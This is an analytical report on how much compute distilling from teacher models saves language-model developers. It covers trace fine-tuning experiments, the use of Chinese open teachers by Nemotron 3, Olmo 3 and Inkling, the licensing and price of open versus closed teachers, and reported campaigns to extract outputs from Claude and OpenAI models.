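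Raoof and colleagues' agent experiments suggest that traces and RL do different jobs. They measured several versions of Qwen3-8B on three agent tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| RL only | 3.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 GLM-4.7 traces | 15.9% |
| A different set of GLM-4.7 traces | 15.1% |
| That second set, then RL | 21.7% |

An RL reward for passing all of a task's checks is useless to a model that almost never passes them. After training on the traces, the student sometimes succeeded, and RL could then build on those successes. Across the project's seven tests, training on 10,000 traces followed by a round of RL gave an average score of 27.9 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for 100,000 traces without RL.

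The two routes were also closer in compute than the tenfold figure suggests. The main RL run used 24 chips for about 46 hours, or roughly 1,100 chip-hours. Fine-tuning on 10,000 traces took 160 chip-hours on newer, faster chips, so 100,000 traces would take about 1,600 if the time grows in proportion. Generating the extra traces would add to that. A teacher seems to save the most compute at the start, when the student can't yet do the task at all.

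Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, it argues that models typically need large-scale RL, in which they learn from their own trial and error, to reason well across many environments. It concludes that labs with little compute will probably still need to build that capacity themselves.

A model can also match a distilled one mainly through RL. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with RL, was slightly more accurate on contest mathematics than Moshkov and colleagues' distilled model of the same size. The compute used to train QwQ-32B is not public, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute distillation saves. But it does show that RL at 32 billion parameters can do better than the 47 percent DeepSeek reported on AIME.

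### Was the ability already in the base model?

Skeptics of these savings point to the few-example studies. They argue that a thousand traces can turn an ordinary Qwen model into a strong reasoner but can hardly contain much of what it knows. That knowledge must come mostly from Alibaba's pretraining, and the traces only teach the model to use it at length. On this view, the student mainly reflects direct use of Qwen, and R1 or Gemini contributed almost nothing that would count as training compute.

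A result from Guha and colleagues fits this view. They had the teacher write 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and tried several ways of choosing the best half. Training on a half chosen by having another model verify the answers gave an average score of 40.0 percent, compared with 41.6 for a random half. Many wrong solutions should hurt a student that learned mathematical content from the traces more than one that learned mainly how to go about a long solution. Deleting wrong answers can in principle make a student more reliable than its teacher, but that effect didn't appear here.

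Other results count against the view that the base model already has the ability and only needs prompting, at least for smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on 17,000 R1 traces scored 14.3 percent on AIME 2024, no better than its 15.0 percent before that training. The final model, trained on 1.2 million traces, scored 69.0 percent. Better questions and a different teacher explain some of the increase, but with the recipe held fixed, scores on most tests kept rising up to about a million examples, far more than prompting alone should require. Guha and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter students on the small curated sets from LIMO and s1.1, and their own data did better at every scale they tried.

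When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the same traces in place of Qwen, it improved from 43.2 to 83.8 percent on MATH and from 15.8 to 75.2 percent on an easier contest. Its gains were often larger than Qwen's. Llama started out much weaker at mathematics but came most of the way to the Qwen student's scores, so the traces must have contributed a good deal. The Qwen student still scored higher, so the base model mattered too.

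A base model may already have learned from reasoning traces before distillation, since web text from after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, could contain some. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek ran one of its RL experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. The model's gains under RL, such as from 4.6 to 18.1 percent on AIME 2025, therefore did not come from outside traces. The same can't be assumed of newer base models, and experiments that start from them may understate the teacher's contribution or overstate that of RL.

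The share of a student's ability that comes from its teacher seems to depend on the student's size. A thousand traces bring out a lot of ability that a 32-billion-parameter model already had, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs hundreds of thousands of traces and gets more of its ability from the teacher.

### Are the gains narrow?

A student can also do well on a test because its training data resembles the test or contains leaked test problems. The best check is problems that appeared after the training data. DeepSeek released its students in January 2025, shortly before the mathematics contests AIME 2025 and HMMT, a harder high school tournament. Guha and colleagues used both contests as tests. They did not use any of the four tests below while developing their recipe, and they removed training examples that closely matched test questions.

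| Test | Untaught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Guha and colleagues' final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 42.7 |
| Programming problems, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |

The gains on the two mathematics contests are large, and memorized answers cannot explain them for DeepSeek's student. Its score fell by 13 points between the 2024 and 2025 AIME, but the undistilled model's score also fell, by 7 points. With only 30 problems a year, a few hard ones can change a score that much. R1 solved about 75 percent of the 2025 problems, close to its 2024 score.

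Moshkov and colleagues tested their model under even stricter conditions in the AI Mathematical Olympiad's second progress prize. The competition used 50 national-level problems that the organizers had never put online, and it set tight limits on computing. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model won by solving 34. The traces alone don't explain the score, because the model could run code and its developers had optimized the whole system for the competition. But the result shows that distilled models can solve problems they haven't seen.

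By contrast, neither distilled model beat the undistilled one on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Guha and colleagues found that more traces didn't help on this test. Long reasoning cannot recover a fact that the student never learned, and 800,000 or 1.2 million traces about mathematics and code contain few such facts.

Gains spread to neighboring subjects, though unevenly. Guha and colleagues trained separate students, each on 31,600 QwQ-32B traces from a single subject. The table compares the students' average scores on the same tests with those of the model before this training.

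| Traces | Coding tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Mathematics only | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |
| Coding only | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |

Mathematics traces raised the science scores by 24 points, which makes sense because one of the two science tests is an engineering entrance exam with a lot of calculation. Coding traces raised scores in mathematics, science and coding. But the student trained only on mathematics traces scored lower on coding than the model did before distillation. For that student, an estimate of the compute saved by using a teacher would be strongly positive if based on the mathematics or science scores, but negative if based on the coding scores.

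Agent traces are narrower still. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks. The best source for fixing software bugs raised an 8-billion-parameter student to 32.3 percent on a bug-fixing test but only 6.4 percent on a test of command-line work. Questions from a help forum for computer users raised it to 13.3 percent on bug fixing and 10.9 percent on command-line work. A mix of the top four sources did well on both tests, and the 32-billion-parameter student trained on the final mixture also improved on tests that weren't used to design the mixture. On one of these, which sets tasks in medical record systems, it rose from 6.8 to 47.8 percent. A student seems to need varied traces to gain broad skills, even when its teacher is capable.

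Distilled models are weakest at factual recall. Epoch AI warns that developers may optimize them for particular benchmarks, citing OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse than the originals on tests that require a lot of knowledge. It also doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. RL had mixed effects on recall even in R1 itself, which scored higher than V3 on short factual questions in English (30.1 percent to 24.9) but lower on a similar Chinese test (63.7 to 68.0).

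### Does the student only copy the style?

The oldest objection dates from 2023, when Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters at first thought the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Accuracy tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's style and confidence but closed little of the gap in ability.

Most of that criticism doesn't apply to models trained on reasoning traces. Gudibande and colleagues trained their student models on ordinary chat answers, not on traces that show the work. Contest problems also have a single correct answer, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score. A model that had learned only to sound like R1 could not have achieved the scores on AIME 2025 and HMMT.

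A milder version of the objection still holds, because the form of a trace evidently matters a great deal. When Guha and colleagues used Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, to write the coding traces, the student averaged 0.5 percent on the coding tests, compared with 29.5 percent when they used QwQ-32B. Phi-4-reasoning-plus can certainly program better than that, so something about the way it wrote its answers must have failed to transfer to the student. Raoof and colleagues also got better students by keeping only the agent traces with at least five turns, and the advantage remained when they matched the total number of tokens.

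Much of what students learn from traces, then, is how to work through a problem, including how long to keep going, when to check a step and when to start again. These habits are a real ability, since they improve scores on problems the student has never seen. But once someone has found them, a developer can pass them on with very little compute, and a better-designed set of traces from a weaker model can teach them more effectively than a stronger model's traces. That makes it hard to express them as a share of the teacher's training compute.

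## Evidence from large models trained on open teachers' outputs

Most of the students in the last section had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and began as another company's base model. Some developers that pretrain their own large models also use open teachers, and a few publish enough to show which teachers they used, at which stage and for how much text. How much compute the teachers saved is much harder to work out from the developers' reports.

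### Nemotron 3

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family is the best-documented case, because NVIDIA publishes most of the training data along with the weights. The smallest member, Nano, uses about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token. NVIDIA pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) names an open teacher for nearly every dataset NVIDIA added for this model.

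The largest contribution came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model about the same size as Nano. NVIDIA had it rewrite fairly good web pages using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion tokens. That is about 8 percent of Nano's pretraining if Nano saw each token once, though NVIDIA gives some sources more weight than others. Writing the text took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and reading the original pages took perhaps the same amount, so the teacher used about 5 percent as much compute as Nano's pretraining. NVIDIA then adapted the data mixture for its larger models, so several students share that compute.

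Qwen3-235B, a larger Alibaba model, contributed far less text but more of its own reasoning. NVIDIA showed it a scientific document and had it write a graduate-level question answerable without the document. The model then answered the question without seeing the document. The 4.3 million questions and worked answers come to 31.7 billion tokens, about an eighth of a percent of the pretraining total. NVIDIA also used another Qwen model to rewrite its Python code, Microsoft's Phi-4 to clean up 428 billion tokens of web pages containing code, and DeepSeek-R1 to answer mathematics and coding problems.

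Nano's base model scored higher than the base version of its rewriter, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on most tests. It scored 82.9 percent on MATH against Qwen's 61.1, but was slightly behind on a broad test of knowledge (78.6 against 81.1). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting, since the two models differ in almost everything else about their training. Roberts and colleagues also found, at a smaller scale, that a rewriter's ability does not cap the ability of the model that trains on its rewrites.

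Teacher models generated most of the supervised fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-R1 answered Nano's competitive programming problems, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b answered the mathematics problems, and Qwen3-Coder and Moonshot's Kimi K2 carried out command-line tasks. NVIDIA trained on more than 18 million examples. It ran 13,000 steps of 64 sequences, each up to 256,000 tokens long, which comes to at most about 210 billion tokens, or 0.9 percent of the pretraining total.

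Ultra, the largest model in the family, has 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active for each token. Its pretraining on 20 trillion tokens took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of R1. For its fine-tuning data, NVIDIA collected 3.7 million mathematics answers from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.5 million programming traces from gpt-oss-120b. The data also includes software bug fixes by MiniMax and Qwen models and chat replies by Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The two rounds of fine-tuning used about 70 billion tokens in total, roughly a third of a percent of the number used in pretraining.

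NVIDIA later trained a reasoning specialist from Ultra. This specialist was one of the teachers that NVIDIA merged back into the final model. Its fine-tuning mix contains 40 billion tokens, 37 billion of which are science, mathematics and programming traces by DeepSeek's V4 models.

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert describes the latest Nemotron models as "in large part distilled from Chinese, open-weight models". That is a fair description of their fine-tuning. But over the whole of training, most of the tokens from open teachers are web pages that the teachers rewrote, and most of the content in those pages came from other people.

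### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 learned from open teachers before fine-tuning began. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in its midtraining, so the base model had already seen worked reasoning. Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, puts its fine-tuning set at 20 billion tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He also says the Olmo models were trained on outputs from both open and closed models, so only part of what Olmo 3 learned from its teachers came from released weights.

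Ettinger and colleagues say that Olmo 3 narrows the gap to Qwen 3 32B, which was trained on six times as many tokens. In their results, the final version of Olmo 3 is ahead of Qwen on 7 of 16 tests and behind on 9. It leads by 7 points on AIME 2025 and trails by 10 on GPQA. Epoch AI's estimate of the saving from distillation rests partly on a stronger claim, that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens.

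Epoch AI acknowledges that the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation saved, because Ettinger and colleagues also developed better ways to remove duplicate text, choose the mixture of sources and run reinforcement learning. Any of these could account for some of the saving.

Another reason to discount this evidence is that a model of fixed size gains less and less from additional text. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens has had about 170 tokens per parameter, and Qwen 3 had roughly a thousand. Alibaba's last several trillion tokens may therefore have improved the model very little, and a developer that wanted to save compute could have stopped earlier without any teacher.

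The token count also leaves out the compute used to run the teachers. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 project used "millions of GPU hours" on the Frontier supercomputer and on donated cloud credits for synthetic data, while the main pretraining run took slightly under a million. Frontier's chips are older and slower than the H100s used for pretraining, so the hours are not directly comparable, and the synthetic data may have served several purposes. But if producing it took as much compute as pretraining did, the sixfold saving would fall to threefold. Generating training data may not always take as little compute as it did for R1's students, since Lambert notes that much synthetic data work consists of running a model over many tokens to get a few good ones.

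The sixfold figure, however, is an upper limit on the benefit of teaching only if Qwen 3 had no teacher itself. If Alibaba also trained it on text from stronger models, an untaught model of the same quality would have needed more compute than Qwen 3 did, and the comparison would understate the benefit.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and the company pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the rule of six, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the estimate for R1.

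Thinking Machines says in its release announcement for Inkling that it began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5". This confirms the report that Inkling learned from Kimi, a Chinese model, which the venture capital firm Sequoia repeats in its article *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* The announcement gives no token count and doesn't name the other teachers. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says only that some of the data is synthetic.

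Thinking Machines also says that most of the compute went to reinforcement learning (RL), with more than 30 million attempts, and a small fraction to this first step. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the RL would have taken about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 percent of the pretraining compute. Long programming tasks could easily make the real figure several times higher.

Inkling's scores are close to Kimi K2.5's on some tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam without tools (29.7 percent against 29.4) and GPQA (87.2 against 87.9). These similar scores don't show that Inkling inherited its abilities from Kimi K2.5, since Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had quite different teachers, scores 86.7 on GPQA. On a test of command-line work, Inkling beats Kimi K2.5 by 12 points.

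The table collects the documented amounts of text from open teachers.

| Student | Stage | Teachers | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Pretraining | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.1 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Pretraining | Qwen3-235B | 31.7 billion tokens of science questions and answers |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Supervised fine-tuning | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and others | Up to 210 billion tokens, including repeats |
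| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Supervised fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5 and others | Up to 70 billion tokens |
| Ultra's reasoning specialist | Fine-tuning after RL | DeepSeek-V4 models | 37 billion tokens |
| Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | A mix of open and closed models | 20 billion tokens |
| Inkling | Fine-tuning before RL | Open models including Kimi K2.5 | No figure given |

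### Is it only a cheap start?

Many researchers think that traces from a stronger model mostly give a lab a starting point that takes little compute, and that later gains come from the lab's own RL. In Raoof and colleagues' agent experiments, for instance, RL achieved little until the student had trained on traces.

Lambert points out that most of the compute in RL goes into generating the model's own attempts, which text from another model cannot replace. So a lab with an excellent teacher still needs the chips for RL, along with realistic tasks and reliable ways to check answers, none of which come with a set of traces.

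A lab can also get started without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model. A lab can also sample many answers from its own model, fine-tune it on the correct ones and repeat, or pay human experts to write out solutions. These options take more compute or money than using a teacher, but a company that can pretrain a model like Inkling has the resources for any of them.

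R1-Zero allows a rough estimate of how much RL compute a lab can save by starting from open teachers' outputs. Its RL took at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and a run of the same length on a model with Ultra's 55 billion active parameters would take about 5 × 10²³. If NVIDIA avoided an entire run of that kind by using open teachers, it saved compute equal to about 8 percent of Ultra's pretraining, for an A/C of about 1.08. The saving would be larger for a lab whose RL is much bigger than DeepSeek's was. The estimate leaves out anything Ultra gained from rewritten pretraining text.

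In reply, Sequoia's article grants that distillation doesn't explain all of China's lead in open models, but says that a stronger teacher "converts part of that expensive discovery process into a cheaper learning problem". On this view, a teacher makes it cheaper to close the final gap between a strong base model and a near-frontier system. Sequoia gives no measurements, and it is advocating for American labs to sell training rights to other Western companies. But NVIDIA's results give the argument some support.

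The reasoning specialist is the most interesting case because NVIDIA trained it on traces after Ultra had already been through fine-tuning and a large RL stage covering every kind of task. Fine-tuning on the 40-billion-token mix took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of Ultra's pretraining compute. NVIDIA then did more RL, mostly on subjects outside science and mathematics.

| Test | Ultra after RL | Reasoning specialist | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main teacher |
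|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 25.6 | 32.1 | 34.5 |
| GPQA | 85.0 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) | 84.5 | 92.5 | 88.0 |
| Harder contest mathematics (Apex Shortlist) | 68.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 |

The specialist had already been through a lot of RL, yet it gained 16.5 points on the harder mathematics test and came within a point of its teacher. This suggests that traces do more than help a model get started, though NVIDIA doesn't separate their effect from that of the RL that followed. NVIDIA does say that it turned the RL toward other subjects because the model was already outstanding in mathematics, code and natural science after the fine-tuning.

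Little of that gain on Humanity's Last Exam reached the model that NVIDIA released. When NVIDIA merged its specialists into Ultra by having them grade Ultra's own text, Ultra's score rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, about a sixth of the way to the specialist's. According to NVIDIA, the specialist had learned kinds of reasoning from DeepSeek's traces that Ultra rarely produced, so the specialist had little to grade. If this is right, a student learns some abilities more easily from a teacher's written work than from training on its own attempts, which counts against the view that traces matter only at the start.

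The scores of Ultra itself at successive stages give a more mixed picture.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After RL | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| Command-line work (Terminal Bench) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
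| Customer-service tools (TauBench Telecom) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
| Avoiding made-up answers (OmniScience) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 |

In mathematics and competitive programming, where NVIDIA had millions of traces from open teachers, Ultra was within four points of its final score before any RL. For web research, customer-service tools and avoiding made-up answers, most of the improvement came later. Each side therefore has a good case on some tasks. The last column also partly reflects outside models, because some of the specialists merged into the final model, including the reasoning specialist, had trained on those models' traces. The first column includes everything Ultra learned in pretraining, so it doesn't isolate what the traces added.

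A developer could settle the matter by training one large base model twice with the same RL method, once after fine-tuning on an open teacher's traces and once without them. It would continue the second run until the two models were equally good, then compare the compute. DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B came close to this experiment, but it stopped while the model was still far behind the distilled one. Neither NVIDIA nor Thinking Machines appears to have published such a comparison for Ultra or Inkling. Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 with RL straight from the base model, skipping fine-tuning, but that model isn't a clean control because its base model had seen reasoning traces in midtraining.

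NVIDIA did run controlled tests of synthetic pretraining text, each on about 100 billion tokens at the end of training:

- Adding questions modeled on the training sets of public benchmarks raised a model's GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9 percent. It added only 1.8 points on a broad knowledge test and almost nothing in mathematics.
- Qwen3-30B-A3B turned statements from Wikipedia into quiz questions, and adding these raised a multiple-choice test of factual recall from 40.2 to 50.2 percent.
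- A set of legal texts and questions, many of them written or processed by Qwen3-235B, raised the average on a legal test from 64.6 to 74.7 percent.

These gains are large for about half a percent of a pretraining run, but they are narrow. In the second test, the facts came from Wikipedia, and Qwen only turned them into questions. As with R1's students, any estimate of the compute saved would depend on which test is used.

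The two sides are partly counting different things. The estimate of what a teacher saves covers the FLOP in a final training run, where the saving seems small for a large developer. What Sequoia calls "discovery" also covers failed experiments, abandoned recipes and the months spent finding out what works. Denain and Wu showed that developers spend several times as much on that work as on final runs, but no one has published a figure for how much of it NVIDIA or Thinking Machines avoided by starting from DeepSeek's or Kimi's outputs.

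### From Chinese labs to Western developers

Most of the teachers above come from China: DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu AI's GLM and the MiniMax models. The main exceptions are gpt-oss-120b and Phi-4. The students come from three American organizations, NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI and Thinking Machines. Guha and colleagues also used Chinese teachers for their open datasets, as did Raoof and colleagues.

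Once a developer publishes text generated by a teacher model, other developers can train on it too. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose training mix is 12.7 percent NVIDIA's specialized and fine-tuning-style datasets and about 3.6 percent NVIDIA's synthetic code. Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote much of this text, and the German developers repeat some of the datasets five or six times. *EngGPT2* (2026), on another model billed as "sovereign", reports using one of the same datasets. The dataset's license requires anyone who distributes a model trained on the data to follow the terms of the Qwen and DeepSeek licenses. European developers who distribute such a model can therefore have legal obligations to two Chinese companies, although they may never have run either company's models.

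Sequoia attributes the pattern to licensing. A Western lab may legally train on Kimi's outputs, while the terms of service for GPT and Claude forbid using their outputs to build competing models. Lambert agrees that the terms forbid this but says American companies have rarely enforced them. Sequoia also reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. That figure measures direct use of Qwen's weights and doesn't count models trained on Qwen's outputs.

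Distillation can pass on more than ability. NVIDIA found that some teachers occasionally produced reasoning that favored a particular country politically, with phrases such as "our nation" or "our values", and it filtered out every matching example. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that may be censored.

Supporters of chip controls worry about a different flow, in which developers short of compute learn from stronger models. NVIDIA designs the chips and is hardly short of them, so its heavy use of Chinese teachers suggests that good open teachers are convenient even for a company that could do without them. The Allen Institute is closer to a developer short of compute. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone" and says that the Olmo project had neither the chips nor the cash to produce its synthetic data without research credits. Epoch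 AI points out that the richest labs can also copy from poorer ones by studying and using their open models.

The public record is also uneven, because NVIDIA and the Allen Institute publish their data, so their teachers are known, while the leading American labs publish almost nothing about theirs. Distillation in the other direction, from closed American models to Chinese ones, is known mainly from accusations. Western developers' use of Chinese teachers also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release strong models. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. If they did, Western developers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind.

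## What open weights add over paid access to a closed model

If Chinese companies stopped releasing strong models, a developer who wanted a teacher could still pay for one. The strongest models are closed, but customers can buy their text, and most distillation needs nothing more than text. A release therefore passes on extra compute only to the extent that students could not have learned as much without it:

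compute the release adds = A(student of the open teacher) − A(student of the best other teacher within reach)

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP of its own, and distilling from an open teacher raises the student's adjusted compute to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gain over having no teacher is 0.8 × 10²⁴. If a closed teacher would have raised the same student to 1.5 × 10²⁴, releasing the open weights added only 0.3 × 10²⁴. Nobody has published these figures for a real pair of teachers, but we can still compare what each kind of access gives a developer and look at how much other models have already gained through distillation from closed ones.

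### The two kinds of access

| | Open-weight model the developer runs | Closed model behind a paid interface |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Yes | Yes, often from a stronger model |
| Full reasoning traces | Yes | Usually hidden |
| Token probabilities | For the whole vocabulary | Not in the detail that probability matching needs |
| Volume | As much as the developer's chips can write | As much as the provider allows and the budget covers |
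| Price | The cost of computing | Whatever the provider charges |
| Right to train on the outputs | Depends on the license, often granted | Generally refused for competing models |
| Risk of being cut off | None after the download | Always present |

Access to reasoning traces is probably the most important advantage of open weights, since student models learn much more from traces than from bare answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (Remler and Hayum, CNAS, 2026) reports that many American developers hide their models' reasoning so that rivals cannot train on it. Lambert, in Interconnects, suspects that Google stopped showing Gemini's traces for this reason, after some early research on reasoning had built on them.

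Lambert also points out that closed interfaces do not return the information needed for distillation in its original, strict form. A developer needs the weights to match a teacher's probabilities or have the teacher grade a student's text token by token. Alibaba's on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning, so having the weights can be a real advantage. But these methods are easiest to use when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, which R1 and its Qwen students did not. A developer who pretrains a new model can adopt the teacher's vocabulary, but one who builds on another company's base model mostly has to keep that model's vocabulary.

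Price matters most for pretraining text. Generating the 2.1 trillion tokens of web pages for Nemotron 3 Nano took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the chips ran at only 5 percent of an H800's top speed, that would take about 73,000 chip-hours, or $150,000 at $2 an hour. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) puts the price of output from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large open model, at $3.48 per million tokens. At that price, 2.1 trillion tokens would cost $7.3 million. Closed models can cost even more. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report that found American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

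The price is rarely an obstacle to fine-tuning for a large developer. Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens would cost about $70,000 at DeepSeek's price and $700,000 at ten times that price. A company that can pretrain a model like Inkling can afford either.

### Permission to train on the outputs

The terms of most major closed providers forbid customers to train competing systems on their outputs, according to *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026), an article for a Berkeley law journal. Lambert writes in Interconnects that before the Chinese cases, there was only one prominent case of a provider restricting a company's accounts over this. Elon Musk testified this year that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

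Licenses for open-weight models can attach conditions, as Qwen's and DeepSeek's do to NVIDIA's datasets, so open weights don't always mean that a developer may train on a model's text. CNAS notes that OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, lets customers limit their requests to models whose authors permit distillation.

American law gives closed providers little protection against distillation beyond their own terms of service. Copyright requires a human author, so it does not protect text that a model wrote by itself. A contract binds the customer who accepted the terms, but Tiwari explains that it doesn't bind someone who obtains the text later. She thinks trade secret law might help. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes with a bot could be improper even though each quote was public. Sokhansanj doubts that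 this reasoning applies to distillation, because the case concerned a proprietary database and copied software code. He thinks computer fraud law is more promising, but only against people who get around a provider's access controls, since breaking the terms of service is generally not enough.

The ban on training with a closed model's outputs most deters American companies that fear a lawsuit or the loss of an account they depend on. An open-weight teacher model therefore adds more for them than for a foreign developer willing to ignore the terms.

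### What developers took from closed models anyway

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways to collect its models' outputs despite its restrictions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign.

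Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Applying his assumption to each developer gives the last column below.

| Accused developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
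| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

These figures are rough because the accuser supplied the counts and not every exchange produces a training example. Developers also use strong models to clean existing data.

Lambert expects DeepSeek's campaign to have had a negligible effect on its next large model. He thinks it was probably the work of a small team, and in some of the exchanges DeepSeek only asked Claude to grade answers or rephrase politically sensitive ones. The volume alone doesn't show that the effect was negligible, though, since 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens is a third to nearly nine tenths of the dataset that DeepSeek used to make all six R1-Distill models. Lambert calls the Moonshot and MiniMax total substantial and thinks it could meaningfully improve a model's later training, noting that a tenfold expansion of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set would be reasonable. Even so, he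 doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in what the Chinese labs have achieved.

CNAS is more worried. Remler and Hayum argue that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put this much effort into distillation if it did not benefit them. That is a fair inference, but it shows only that the companies expected to gain something. Their comparison of volumes is weaker. Dividing 150 to 400 billion tokens equally among the three labs gives each only 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion they cite for R1's fine-tuning dataset, though they say each share would exceed it "by orders of magnitude". An equal split also hides that MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three and still makes some of China's strongest models.

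Some argue that distillation from closed models spares Chinese developers' limited chips, because the teacher runs on American ones. The saving is small, since generating 400 billion tokens with an open teacher of R1's size would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 percent of R1's training compute. If closed teachers gave these developers a large advantage, it came from the quality of the teachers' text.

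Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of the leading Chinese labs this year, thinks that independent Chinese companies such as Moonshot distill mainly because they are short of good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay software engineers and consultants to produce training examples. Labs inside Alibaba, Xiaomi or ByteDance can draw on data from the rest of the company, so Xu expects them to need distillation less. However, Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distillation, which fits this account poorly.

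In an April memorandum, the White House accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its open-weight Kimi K3. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, reported that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this and that Moonshot did not respond before publication. That week, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

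In October, Anthropic said that Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had tried to distill Claude while developing GLM-5.3. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Straits Times published the Reuters report as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

The fullest published defense of the accused companies comes from academics at Fudan University, not from the companies themselves. They point out that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna also learned from GPT models without anyone calling it theft. They add that a developer cannot copy an efficient network design, such as DeepSeek's, by collecting a model's answers. Both points are right, but neither shows whether the alleged exchanges took place or what they contributed.

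### How the value of a release depends on closed access

If developers can learn enough from closed models, an open release passes on little additional training compute to them through distillation. A lab with 300 billion tokens of Claude's agent work may gain almost nothing by adding 10 billion from an open model that is weaker at the same tasks. In that case, an estimate that credits the open release with everything gained by models trained on its outputs would be too high.

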